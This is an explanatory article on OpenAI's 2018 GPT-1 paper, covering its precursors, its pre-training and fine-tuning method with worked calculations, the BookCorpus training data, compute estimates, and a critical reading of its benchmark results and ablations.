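# The GPT-1 paper (2018): generative pre-training and the start of the GPT line

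## What problem did the paper address, and what did it build on?

The GPT-1 paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), introduced the first model in the line that led to GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Alec Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever wrote it at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. They trained a neural network to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted copies of it to separate language tasks, such as answering exam questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The adapted copies beat the best results published up to June 2018 on 9 of the 12 datasets tried.

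The network was a *language model*, a system that assigns probabilities to the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. After "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", a good language model might give "tea" a probability of 0.7, "coffee" 0.2 and "gravel" almost nothing. If the book does continue with "tea", training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers inside the network, to make "tea" slightly more probable next time. Nobody has to label the book, because the correct next token is already in the text.

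### Scarce labels, plentiful text

Most language systems at the time learned from labelled data, meaning examples that a person has marked with the right answer. In one item from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, one sentence describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd, the other describes a man driving down a lonely road, and the label is "contradiction". SNLI was the largest of the paper's 12 datasets, with about 550,000 examples, while RTE, another set of sentence pairs, had 2,490. The unlabelled book collection had roughly a billion words. Labels made for one task were also of little use for others. Half a million pairs marked for contradiction do little to help a system grade film reviews, so researchers tended to design a network for each task and train it on that task's own examples.

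In its post announcing the work, OpenAI gave the cost of labelling as the main reason to look for alternatives to supervised learning, which relies on labelled data and can require large, clean and expensive datasets. A method that doesn't need labels can scale with the available computing power and raw text.

In 2018, researchers generally agreed that raw text should help with language tasks, but they agreed much less on how to use it. Radford and colleagues describe two gaps. Researchers did not know which training objective produced knowledge that carried over best to other tasks, because language modelling, machine translation and judging the coherence of a passage had each done best on different tests. They also disagreed on how to apply that knowledge to a new task. Some altered the network for every task, some used elaborate training schedules, and some added secondary training objectives.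 The paper addresses both gaps by training a network to predict the next token, then training the same network further on labelled examples.

### What earlier systems carried over

The most widely used answer before 2018 was the word vector. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe assigned each word a list of numbers, computed from large text collections so that words with similar neighbours got similar lists. A review classifier could then start with similar lists for "dreadful" and "awful", even if only one of them occurred in its labelled examples. These vectors improved results on a wide range of tasks, but OpenAI noted that they came from simple models that used only information about which words occur near each other.

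Word vectors also represent only individual words. "Bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and "dog bites man" has the same vectors as "man bites dog". Another network had to learn from the task's labeled examples whatever the task required about word order, negation or what a pronoun refers to.

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Andrew Dai and Quoc Le trained a network on unlabelled text, a stage now called *pre-training*. They then carried over the whole network, with all its learned parameters, and continued training it on a smaller labelled dataset, which is called *fine-tuning*. GPT-1 used the same basic method three years later. Dai and Le's network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one step at a time and keeps a running memory, and they used it to classify documents.

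Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder pushed the same idea further in early 2018 with ULMFiT. They fine-tuned a single LSTM language model on each of several classification datasets and got the best results of the time. During fine-tuning, they released the network's layers for training a few at a time, and Radford and colleagues cite this as an example of an "intricate" learning scheme. But OpenAI's post named such techniques as a likely source of further improvement.

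Radford and colleagues make the same two criticisms of both systems, that they were tested only on text classification and that their LSTMs limited them to short-range prediction. The first is true, but the second is a competitor's judgment that the GPT-1 experiments test only in part.

ELMo, which Matthew Peters and colleagues also released in early 2018, dealt with the "bank" problem. It ran a pre-trained language model over the whole sentence and used the network's internal values as word vectors, so a word's vector depended on the words around it. ELMo did well on a broader set of tasks than ULMFiT, but each task still needed its own specially designed second network, which took these vectors as extra input and had many parameters that only labelled examples could train. ELMo's training text was about as large as OpenAI's book collection, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model couldn't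 learn from it how one paragraph relates to the next.

The LSTM's replacement, the *transformer*, came from work on machine translation and was published in 2017 by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues. It is a network in which each position in a text draws information from other positions by a mechanism called attention. The current position can draw directly on a name that occurred 300 tokens ago, whereas in an LSTM that name can affect the next prediction only if information about it remains in the running memory after 300 updates.

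The original transformer had two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. In early 2018, Peter Liu and colleagues used only the decoder in a system that wrote Wikipedia articles from long source documents. In a *decoder-only* transformer, each position can use only earlier positions. Next-token training needs this restriction because a model with access to the next token would have nothing to predict. Radford and colleagues adopted the design and credited Liu's paper.

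### New parts and borrowed parts

Nearly every component of GPT-1 existed by the spring of 2018. Next-token prediction was a standard objective, pre-training followed by fine-tuning came from Dai and Le, and the network architecture came from Vaswani and Liu. Some of the smaller techniques also had precedents. Marek Rei had trained on a language-modelling objective alongside a labelled task, and Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues had fed a pair of sentences through a network as one sequence. OpenAI described the approach as a combination of two existing ideas, transformers and unsupervised pre-training.

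The paper's contribution was to replace the LSTM used by Dai and Le, and then by Howard and Ruder, with a transformer, and to extend the technique of turning structured inputs into a single sequence to every task. A passage, a question and a candidate answer became one string of tokens, which the pre-trained network could process with almost no changes to its architecture. This made it possible to try one model on entailment, question answering, paraphrase and story completion as well as classification. None of the fine-tuned language models the paper cites had covered that range.

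### The sentiment neuron

GPT-1's use of plain prediction also built on earlier work at OpenAI, which *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes. Radford, Sutskever and their colleague Rafał Józefowicz trained a variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had 4,096 units, each one number in its running memory, and its only task was to predict the next character. Training took a month on four graphics processors (GPUs) at 12,500 characters a second, or roughly 32 billion characters in total.

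The team then tested whether those 4,096 numbers were useful for other tasks. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a much-studied set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The network processed each sentence, and a linear classifier with one weight per unit used the resulting values to predict the label. It was right 91.8% of the time, against a previous best of 90.2%. A version of the classifier matched one established system with 11 labelled examples and the strongest earlier system with 232, though both of those systems had trained on 6,920.

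The researchers fitted the classifier with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes a weight to zero unless it clearly improves the fit, and noticed that few units still had any weight. To their surprise, a single unit carried almost all of the sentiment signal. Its value jumped at words like "best" and "horrendous", and it also shifted at the ends of phrases and sentences, after words with no sentiment of their own. Applying a threshold to this unit alone classified IMDB film reviews about as well as baseline methods, according to *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, a blog history of Radford's papers.

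The researchers could also set the unit by hand while the network generated text, and the reviews came out positive or negative to match. This matters more than the accuracy figure because it showed that the network's own predictions depended on the unit. The accuracy alone could have reflected an accidental correlation between the unit and sentiment that the classifier exploited.

The network received no labels during its month of training, and it probably learned to track sentiment because doing so helps with prediction. Once a reviewer has complained that the zip broke on the first day, "returned it" becomes more likely and "love it" less likely for the next several hundred characters. A network that tracks the reviewer's attitude makes smaller errors, so training favours parameters that do this. Labels added afterwards are needed only to identify a distinction the network already makes,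 which would explain why so few were enough. If this works for attitude, it might work for grammar, facts about the world or the plot of a story, since knowing these also makes text easier to predict. OpenAI similarly suggested that the effect was "a general property of certain large neural networks" that predict the next step of their input.

One result on one kind of text is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The researchers had chosen Amazon reviews because they resembled the test material, and attitude probably does more to determine the next word in reviews than in most other writing. The network did worse as the input became less like reviews. Its performance levelled off on Yelp reviews, which the researchers thought was because those reviews covered businesses while Amazon's covered products. Results were also weaker on long documents, and the researchers suspected that the network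 had trouble retaining information over hundreds or thousands of characters. They called the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear".

Those weaknesses correspond closely to the choices made the following year, which were more varied text with long unbroken passages and a network with better access to distant context. OpenAI's 2018 post traces the GPT-1 approach directly to the sentiment work. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1* even calls the review model "GPT-0(ish)", but its larger point is that Radford and his co-authors were interested in prediction mainly as a way to learn good internal representations for other tasks, and that the text the model could write was secondary.

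### OpenAI in 2017 and early 2018

In 2017 OpenAI was two years old and had made little progress towards its stated goal of artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as a person. The intriguing exception, according to a Wall Street Journal podcast (transcript on Podchaser), was the work of Radford and a small team on Amazon reviews. The laboratory had relied on donations from its co-founder Elon Musk, but by that autumn its leaders had concluded that they needed far more money, mostly for computing power, as Piedmont Exedra reported from a later trial.

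Steven Levy gave an inside account of the work in a 2023 feature for WIRED. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's summary, Levy stresses that Radford persisted with language models and that Sutskever immediately saw the transformer's value. In an extract on Longreads, Radford recalls a late night at the office spent naming things the model surely could not do, quickly writing a test for each, and finding that it "could kind of do x".

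Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 5 May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against the company, that Musk had called an early AI system "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. The reports do not establish that the system was GPT-1. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) calls it "a ChatGPT predecessor". KTVU's *Live updates* describe an early AI chat demonstration by one employee and say that Musk missed the point of it. Piedmont Exedra, which appears to cover the same episode, mentions only a project in early development and an engineer who took the criticism so hard that he "almost left the field".

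None of them names the model. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, four months before the paper came out, so he was probably not judging the finished GPT-1. A chat demonstration is also an odd description of GPT-1, which OpenAI built to fine-tune on language tests. The model may have been an unpublished prototype. Brockman was also a defendant, and it suited his side to portray Musk as not understanding AI.

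### The name

The term "GPT" does not appear in the paper. Its results tables list the system as "Finetuned Transformer LM" (LM stands for language model), and OpenAI's post gives it no other name. The code repository, which the software index Ecosyste.ms dates to 11 June 2018, is named "finetune-transformer-lm".

Levy writes in the Longreads passage that Radford and his collaborators named the model GPT-1, for "generatively pretrained transformer", but what they published in June 2018 does not support this. They may have used the abbreviation among themselves, though the "1" would have been strange before there was a second model. The abbreviation was in print by October 2018, when Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced BERT, a rival pre-trained transformer, and called OpenAI's system the Generative Pre-trained Transformer, or OpenAI GPT. It is unclear whether they coined the name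 or picked it up from someone at OpenAI.

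## How does the method work?

Pre-training took about a month and produced a single network. OpenAI then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, so the copies for exam questions and film reviews started with identical parameters and ended with different ones.

### The pre-training objective

Suppose a text consists of the tokens $u_1, \ldots, u_n$. Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\Theta$, to make the following sum as large as possible:

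$$L_1 = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, given up to $k$ tokens before it. In GPT-1 $k$ is at most 512. Take the sentence about the kettle again, and suppose that after "She filled the kettle and made a pot of" the book continues "tea and sat down". With invented probabilities, the four terms are:

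| Next token | Probability given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| and | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| sat | 0.05 | −2.996 |
| down | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| **Sum** | | **−5.473** |

A perfect predictor would score zero, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so −5.473 is the logarithm of 0.0042, the probability of the whole four-token continuation. The logarithm also makes bad predictions count for more. Raising the probability of "sat" from 0.05 to 0.10 improves the sum by 0.69, while the same increase for "tea" improves it by 0.07.

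Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 18.4 on the book collection. Perplexity is calculated by averaging these logarithms, reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm. A value of 18.4 means that the network's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about 18 equally likely tokens. The perplexity for the four tokens in the table would be 3.9.

### From tokens to a prediction

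The text has to become numbers before the network can use it. OpenAI split it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. After 40,000 merges, common words are single tokens, while rare words are still split into several. Each type of token has its own list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, which is adjusted during training. Each of the 512 positions in the input has an embedding too, and the network adds it to the token's embedding. Without the position embedding, the network would have much less information about word order.

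The resulting 768 numbers at each position then pass through 12 identical *blocks*, each with its own parameters. A block has two parts.

The attention part moves information between positions. It has 12 *heads*, which work side by side on 64 numbers each. In each head, every position $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

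$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / 8)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / 8)}$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1, and the head's output is the average of the values $v_j$ with these weights. (The 8 is the square root of 64, and keeps the scores from growing too large.) In "Alice gave the letter back because she", a head at "she" might put most of its weight on "Alice", which would copy information about Alice to that position. The condition $j' \le i$ is the mask that makes the model decoder-only. It also makes training efficient, because the network can process 512 tokens at once and learn from a prediction at every position.

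The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth non-linear function called GELU, and reduces them to 768 again. Both parts add their output to their input, so a block adjusts the numbers it receives instead of replacing them.

After the twelfth block, the network compares the final 768 numbers with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. A *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

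### Counting the parameters

The paper gives no parameter count, but the released model makes it possible to work one out. The configuration file distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lists a vocabulary of 40,478. That is the 40,000 merges plus 478 other entries, presumably for the most part the single characters that the merging started from. The documentation of AllenNLP, a software library for language research, names every weight matrix in the released file. With the dimensions from the paper, this gives:

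| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 40,478 × 768 | 31,087,104 |
| Position embeddings | 512 × 768 | 393,216 |
| Attention, one block | 768 × 2,304 + 2,304 + 768 × 768 + 768 | 2,362,368 |
| Feed-forward, one block | 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 3,072 × 768 + 768 | 4,722,432 |
| Normalisation, one block | 4 × 768 | 3,072 |
| All 12 blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| **Whole network** | | **116,534,784** |

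The model has 116.5 million parameters, usually rounded to 117 million. The token embeddings make up more than a quarter of that total, even though they are counted only once. The network uses the same embedding table at the input and the output.

### Fine-tuning

A network that outputs probabilities for 40,478 tokens can't yet answer "entailment, contradiction or neutral?" For this, Radford and colleagues added one new layer. It takes the 768 numbers at the last position of the input, which is the only position that can draw on the whole text, and multiplies them by a matrix $W_y$ with one column per label. A softmax turns the results into probabilities. If $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ are the tokens of a labelled example and $y$ is its correct label, fine-tuning maximises

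$$L_2 = \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x_1, \ldots, x_m)$$

This has the same form as $L_1$, with a label in place of the next token. The authors also kept the original objective going on the task's own text, at half weight:

$$L_3 = L_2 + \lambda L_1, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

While the copy of the model was being trained to judge sentence pairs, it was also still being trained to predict the words in them.

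Fine-tuning adds very few parameters to the model. With three labels, $W_y$ has 2,304 numbers, and the embeddings for three new marker tokens (start, delimiter and end) add another 2,304. Together they make up about 0.004% of the network. Fine-tuning also adjusts all the other parameters, but for most tasks the maximum learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was a quarter of the one used in pre-training. Three passes through the labelled data were usually enough. On RTE, which has 2,490 sentence pairs, three passes in batches of 32 take about 230 updates.

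### Turning tasks into sequences

The network takes a single sequence of tokens as input. A film review already has this form, but many tasks have inputs with several parts, so Radford and colleagues rearranged those inputs into single sequences.

For entailment, the researchers joined the two sentences into one sequence with the delimiter between them. For similarity tasks, they ran the network on both orders of the two sentences and added the two final lists of 768 numbers before the new layer. They used both orders because "What are natural numbers" and "What is the least natural number" are either the same question or not, whichever comes first, but a masked network treats the two orders differently, since it can use the earlier sentence when processing the later one but not the reverse.

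Multiple-choice questions become one sequence per answer. OpenAI gives an item from COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect: "The man broke his toe. What was the CAUSE of this?" The candidates are that he got a hole in his sock and that he dropped a hammer on his foot. The steps are:

1. Build two sequences, each with the statement and question, the delimiter and one candidate.
2. Run the network on each sequence separately and keep the 768 numbers at the last position.
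3. Multiply each list by the same 768 weights to get a single score. Suppose the sock scores 0.4 and the hammer 2.6.
4. Apply a softmax across the candidates. The exponentials are 1.49 and 13.46, so the sock gets a probability of 0.10 and the hammer 0.90.

The hammer is correct, so this item contributes log 0.90, or −0.105, to $L_2$. Equal scores would have contributed −0.693, and training moves the weights away from that outcome. The network processes each candidate separately and compares their scores only in the last step, so the same model can handle two answers or four, but it has to process the passage again for each one.

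Putting the whole input in one sequence removed the need to design a network for each task. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT*, systems for sentence pairs commonly encoded each sentence separately and then used another component to relate them. When both sentences are in one sequence, the ordinary attention heads can relate them. Those heads have already been trained for a month to relate later text to earlier text, whereas a purpose-built comparison component, like the second networks that ELMo needed, has to be trained on the labelled examples alone.

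People still had to choose the input layouts, and the double pass for similarity compensates for a weakness of the masked network. Devlin and colleagues argued that the mask was "sub-optimal" for judging whole sentences and could do real harm on tasks that need an output for each token, such as marking the exact words in a passage that answer a question. None of GPT-1's 12 datasets required an output for each token.

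### The books

GPT-1 was pre-trained on BooksCorpus, also called BookCorpus, which researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT had collected to help match books with their film adaptations. Radford and colleagues write that it contains "over 7,000 unique unpublished books" in genres including adventure, fantasy and romance.

Radford and colleagues valued the book collection most for its long continuous passages. Each training example was 512 consecutive tokens, or very roughly 40 sentences at the collection's average of 13 words per sentence. If the sentences were shuffled, as in ELMo's training text, most of those tokens would help little in predicting the next one. Devlin and colleagues also called unshuffled documents "critical". The argument is plausible, but Radford and colleagues did not test it by training a second model on shuffled books.

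The corpus had very little documentation until Bandy and Vincent examined a copy, still downloadable from its creators' website, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021). The books came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books, so calling them "unpublished" is wrong. The collectors had taken free books of more than 20,000 words.

BookCorpus is supposed to have 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones. Most of the duplicates were there because a book listed under two genres was stored in both folders; 2,101 books occurred twice and six occurred five times. OpenAI's description of the corpus as "over 7,000" unique books fits the lower count, so OpenAI had apparently noticed the duplicates. It is less clear that it removed them. OpenAI put its training data at about 5 gigabytes. Judging by the size of the romance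 folder, that is closer to the size of all 11,038 files (about 4.3 gigabytes) than to that of the 7,185 different books (about 2.8). If the copies stayed in, the network was trained on some books five times as often as others.

The selection was also skewed toward romance, which made up 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of everything listed on Smashwords in 2021. It had 600 files in a category called "Vampires" and little non-fiction. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors contributed, but their calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the corrected figure is about 3,200.

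Nobody asked the writers whose books are in BookCorpus for permission. In an audit of the corpus, Bandy and Vincent found 111 copies of a notice that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes", and 788 copies of another telling readers who had not bought the book to buy it. They conclude that distributing the corpus broke the copyright restrictions of many books, though they leave the exact nature of the violations to legal experts. Their evidence concerns copying and sharing the files, and does not settle the separate legal question of whether training a model on them is also an infringement.

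### How much computing did it take?

OpenAI estimated the computing used in training from the hardware and the running time. Training ran for 30 days on 8 graphics processors, each capable of 12 trillion operations a second (12 TFLOPS) but achieving about a third of that in practice.

$$8 \times 30 \times 12 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 960 \text{ teraflop/s-days} = 0.96 \text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, so this is about $8.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

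The post calls the processor a "P600", which must be a typo for P6000. The P600 has 2 gigabytes of memory and a speed of 1.2 TFLOPS, according to NVIDIA's *Quadro for Desktop Workstations*, while the P6000 has 24 gigabytes and a speed of 12 TFLOPS, according to CIO's *Nvidia's latest Quadro GPU delivers a blistering 12 teraflops of performance*. The model would hardly have fit on a P600 during training, because at the usual four bytes per number, the parameters, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam training algorithm keeps for each parameter take up nearly 1.9 gigabytes before any text is loaded.

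The one-third is less certain. It matches the default that OpenAI used for other laboratories' systems in its survey of training runs, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, where it aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three. The survey also describes a more direct method, which is to count operations. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass that computes the adjustments costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

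$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens processed}$$

The difficulty is the number of tokens, because the sources disagree. Radford and colleagues report 100 epochs, meaning 100 passes through the corpus. Devlin and colleagues, who built BERT to be closely comparable with GPT-1, give one million steps of 32,000 words. The paper's own batch of 64 sequences of 512 tokens comes to 32,768, so the two agree about the size of a step but not about how many there were. They also differ on the length of the corpus, which Devlin and colleagues put at 800 million words and its creators at 985 million. Counting one token per word, which is probably a little low, the estimates are:

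| Basis | Tokens processed | Operations | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and time | not needed | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.96 |
| 100 epochs of 985 million | 98.5 billion | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.80 |
| 100 epochs of 800 million | 80 billion | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.65 |
| 1 million steps | 32.8 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.27 |

The 100 epochs fit OpenAI's estimate well, especially since the rule leaves out the comparisons between positions in attention, which add about 8%. One million steps would be only 33 to 41 epochs, and OpenAI's estimate is 3.6 times the compute they would need. The processors would have run at about 9% of their capacity for a month, which is possible but inefficient. Devlin and colleagues also give GPT-1's fine-tuning learning rate as 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the paper gives 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ for most tasks, so their description of GPT-1's settings isn't fully reliable. The 100 epochs are more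 likely to be right, but no published training log confirms them.

By OpenAI's figure, GPT-1 took about 11 times as much computing to train as the original 2017 transformer, for which the survey gives an estimate of 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Some training runs of the time were still far larger. The survey's estimate for a neural machine translation system is 79 petaflop/s-days, about 80 times as much as GPT-1.

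## What did the experiments show, and do they support the paper's explanation?

Radford and colleagues compared GPT-1 with the best published result on each of their 12 datasets. The scores show the position in June 2018.

| Dataset | Task | Previous best | GPT-1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 35.0 | 45.4 | +10.4 |
| Story Cloze | Which of two endings fits the story? | 77.6 | 86.5 | +8.9 |
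| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 82.3 | 88.1 | +5.8 |
| RACE | School exam questions about a passage | 53.3 | 59.0 | +5.7 |
| SciTail | Entailment, from science exams | 83.3 | 88.3 | +5.0 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 66.1 | 70.3 | +4.2 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, from mixed sources | 80.6 | 82.1 | +1.5 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 81.0 | 82.0 | +1.0 |
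| SNLI | Entailment, from image captions | 89.3 | 89.9 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 | Is this film review positive? | 93.2 | 91.3 | −1.9 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 86.0 | 82.3 | −3.7 |
| RTE | Entailment, from news | 61.7 | 56.0 | −5.7 |

Most of these scores are percentages of correct answers. CoLA and STS-B use correlations multiplied by 100, so guessing scores about 0. QQP and MRPC use F1, which falls both when a model labels sentences with different meanings as equivalent and when it misses pairs that are equivalent.

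RACE shows what the harder tests demand. It has 97,687 questions from English exams in China for pupils aged 12 to 18, according to *EMBRACE* (2023), and each question has four possible answers. In OpenAI's example, a young woman called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she can't afford the postage. A gentleman pays for her, and she then tells him that the letter is empty. Her fiancé had put signs on the envelope telling her that he was well and had found work. The question is why she handed the letter back. One option repeats her excuse about the money, but the right answer is that she already knew what the letter said. A system that only matches words between the passage and the options could easily choose the excuse.

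GPT-1 answered 59.0% of the RACE questions correctly. Guessing gets 25%, and *RACE* (2017), which introduced the dataset, puts the human ceiling at 94.5%.

Some of the previous best scores were much harder to beat than others. On SNLI, MultiNLI and RACE, they came from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models (nine for RACE), while GPT-1 was a single model. On CoLA, QNLI and QQP, they came from baselines that the makers of the GLUE benchmark had published only two months earlier, so other teams had had little time to improve on them. The gains of 10.4, 5.8 and 4.2 points on those three tasks are therefore less impressive than they look. The results on Story Cloze and RACE are better evidence, although training mainly on fiction may have helped GPT-1 choose story endings.

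*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tests into a benchmark with one overall score. It includes tasks with little training data to favour models that share knowledge across tasks. The GPT-1 paper's introduction reports a gain of 5.5 points on GLUE, but its results section gives a score of 72.8 against a previous best of 68.9, a gain of 3.9. OpenAI's post gives the same two scores, and neither document explains the 5.5 figure.

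### The three shortfalls

GPT-1's worst result was on RTE, where its 56.0% accuracy was not far above guessing because the task has only two labels. The system that beat it there had been trained on several tasks at once. Radford and colleagues thought GPT-1 would probably benefit from this too, but they had not tried it.

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, tried something similar that November. They fine-tuned GPT-1 on MultiNLI's 393,000 sentence pairs and then on RTE's 2,490, which raised its RTE score from 56.0 to 69.1. The same method raised its MRPC score from 82.3 to 87.7. Both scores exceed the previous best results that GPT-1 had failed to match, so a shortage of labelled examples probably explains much of the original failure.

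The same experiments give a rough idea of how much scores vary from one attempt to the next. On SST-2, CoLA and MultiNLI, no extra training stage improved the results on the examples that Phang and colleagues used for choosing settings. Their final test scores there therefore come from ordinary fine-tuning, and amount to a repeat of OpenAI's procedure:

| Dataset | OpenAI's test score | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
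| SST-2 | 91.3 | 93.1 |
| CoLA | 45.4 | 47.2 |
| MultiNLI (both test sets) | 81.8 | 80.7 |

The two teams used different software, and perhaps different batch sizes. Even so, a gap of one or two points between two systems evidently doesn't need a deep explanation, and the shortfall on SST-2 was only 1.9 points. The GPT-1 paper gives no error bars. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) were more careful in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, where they repeated every fine-tuning run with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals.

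### Removing one part at a time

To find out where the gains came from, Radford and colleagues ran ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a system) on eight GLUE tasks.

| Dataset (training examples) | Full system | No pre-training | LSTM instead of transformer | No auxiliary objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (393,000) | 81.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 | 81.1 |
| QQP (364,000) | 70.3 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
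| QNLI (108,000) | 88.1 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| SST-2 (67,000) | 91.3 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| CoLA (8,500) | 45.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 | 47.9 |
| STS-B (5,700) | 82.0 | 30.9 | 71.8 | 83.2 |
| MRPC (3,700) | 82.3 | 79.4 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| RTE (2,490) | 56.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.4 |
| **Average** | **74.7** | **59.9** | **69.1** | **75.0** |

Removing pre-training lowered the score on every task and reduced the average by almost 15 points. STS-B alone accounts for 6.4 of those points, because its score fell from 82.0 to 30.9. The other seven tasks lost an average of 9.5 points, and four of them lost about 6 points or less each.

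The collapse on STS-B without pre-training is also due as much to the network as to the task. An earlier ensemble that combined hand-designed features with neural networks had scored 81.0, but a transformer with 117 million parameters can't learn much from 5,700 examples if it starts from random weights. The ablation shows convincingly that this network needs pre-training, but a comparison with a smaller network built for the task would have been a fairer measure of what pre-training adds over the best available alternative.

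The LSTM, which was also pre-trained, beat the transformer without pre-training by 9 points on average, so pre-training mattered more than the choice of network in these tests. The one exception was MultiNLI, the largest of the eight datasets, where the transformer scored 75.7 without pre-training and the LSTM scored 73.7 with it.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining 5.6-point gap between the LSTM and the full system is due to the transformer's design, because the LSTM was also shallower and smaller. It had a single layer of 2,048 units, with about 23 million parameters if its input embeddings had 768 numbers, like the transformer's. The transformer's 12 blocks had 85 million. Depth alone can make a large difference. When Devlin and colleagues increased BERT's depth from 3 layers to 12 and kept its width the same, MultiNLI accuracy rose 6.5 points, from 77.9 to 84.4. The LSTM's deficit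 on MultiNLI is 8.1 points. A fair test would have needed a deeper and larger LSTM.

Radford and colleagues write that their experiments show the transformer can use longer-range context than an LSTM. But the ablations cover only GLUE tasks, where the input is usually a sentence or two. The paper includes no results for a fine-tuned LSTM on RACE or Story Cloze, the two datasets where longer context should help most. Without that comparison, the transformer's strong RACE score is consistent with their explanation but doesn't test it.

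Dropping the auxiliary objective, which kept next-token training going during fine-tuning, raised the average score only slightly, from 74.7 to 75.0. The authors saw a trend in which larger datasets benefit from the objective and smaller ones do not. The trend holds for the three largest datasets, but RTE, the smallest, gained the most from the objective, at 1.6 points. Dropping the objective changed no task's score by more than 2.6 points, so the trend may be partly noise.

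The researchers also varied how many of the pre-trained layers they carried over to the new task. Copying the token embeddings helped, and each additional layer helped further, with a total benefit of up to 9% on MultiNLI. (In the ablation table, pre-training adds 6.1 points on that dataset, which is 8% of the score without it, so the 9% may be a relative figure.) If pre-training had taught the network only about individual words, most of the benefit should have come from the embeddings. The result is good evidence that the network had learned something beyond individual words, though it doesn't show what.

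### Tasks without any training

Radford and colleagues hypothesize that a network trained to predict the next token of a novel learns to perform many tasks because doing so improves its predictions, which would explain why this training helps with exam questions. The hypothesis extends the reasoning behind the sentiment neuron to whole tasks. They add that the transformer's attention makes the resulting knowledge easier to transfer.

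To test the idea, they tried to get answers out of the pre-trained network *zero-shot*, that is, without any fine-tuning on the task. They had to turn each task into a question about probabilities:

- For film reviews, they added the word "very" after the sentence and checked whether the network gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word.
- For CoLA, they averaged the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens and called the sentence acceptable if the average was above a threshold.
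- For RACE, they chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability after the passage and question.
- For Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to, they substituted each candidate for the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the rest of the text. In "The jug wouldn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", the network should find "was too tall" likelier after "the jug" than after "the cupboard".

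The "very positive" or "very negative" trick was right about 80% of the time on SST-2, which OpenAI described as on a par with classic baselines. Fine-tuning adds 11 points. Without fine-tuning, the network did much worse on RACE, where it stayed below a weak sliding-window baseline that looks for the stretch of the passage sharing the most words with the question and answer. The paper that introduced RACE reports 37.3% accuracy for this baseline in one place, but in another reports that it is 28.6% better than guessing, which would be about 32%.

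Performance on all four tasks rose steadily as pre-training went on, while an LSTM's results were more erratic. Networks with random parameters did no better than chance, so the scoring tricks alone were not producing the answers.

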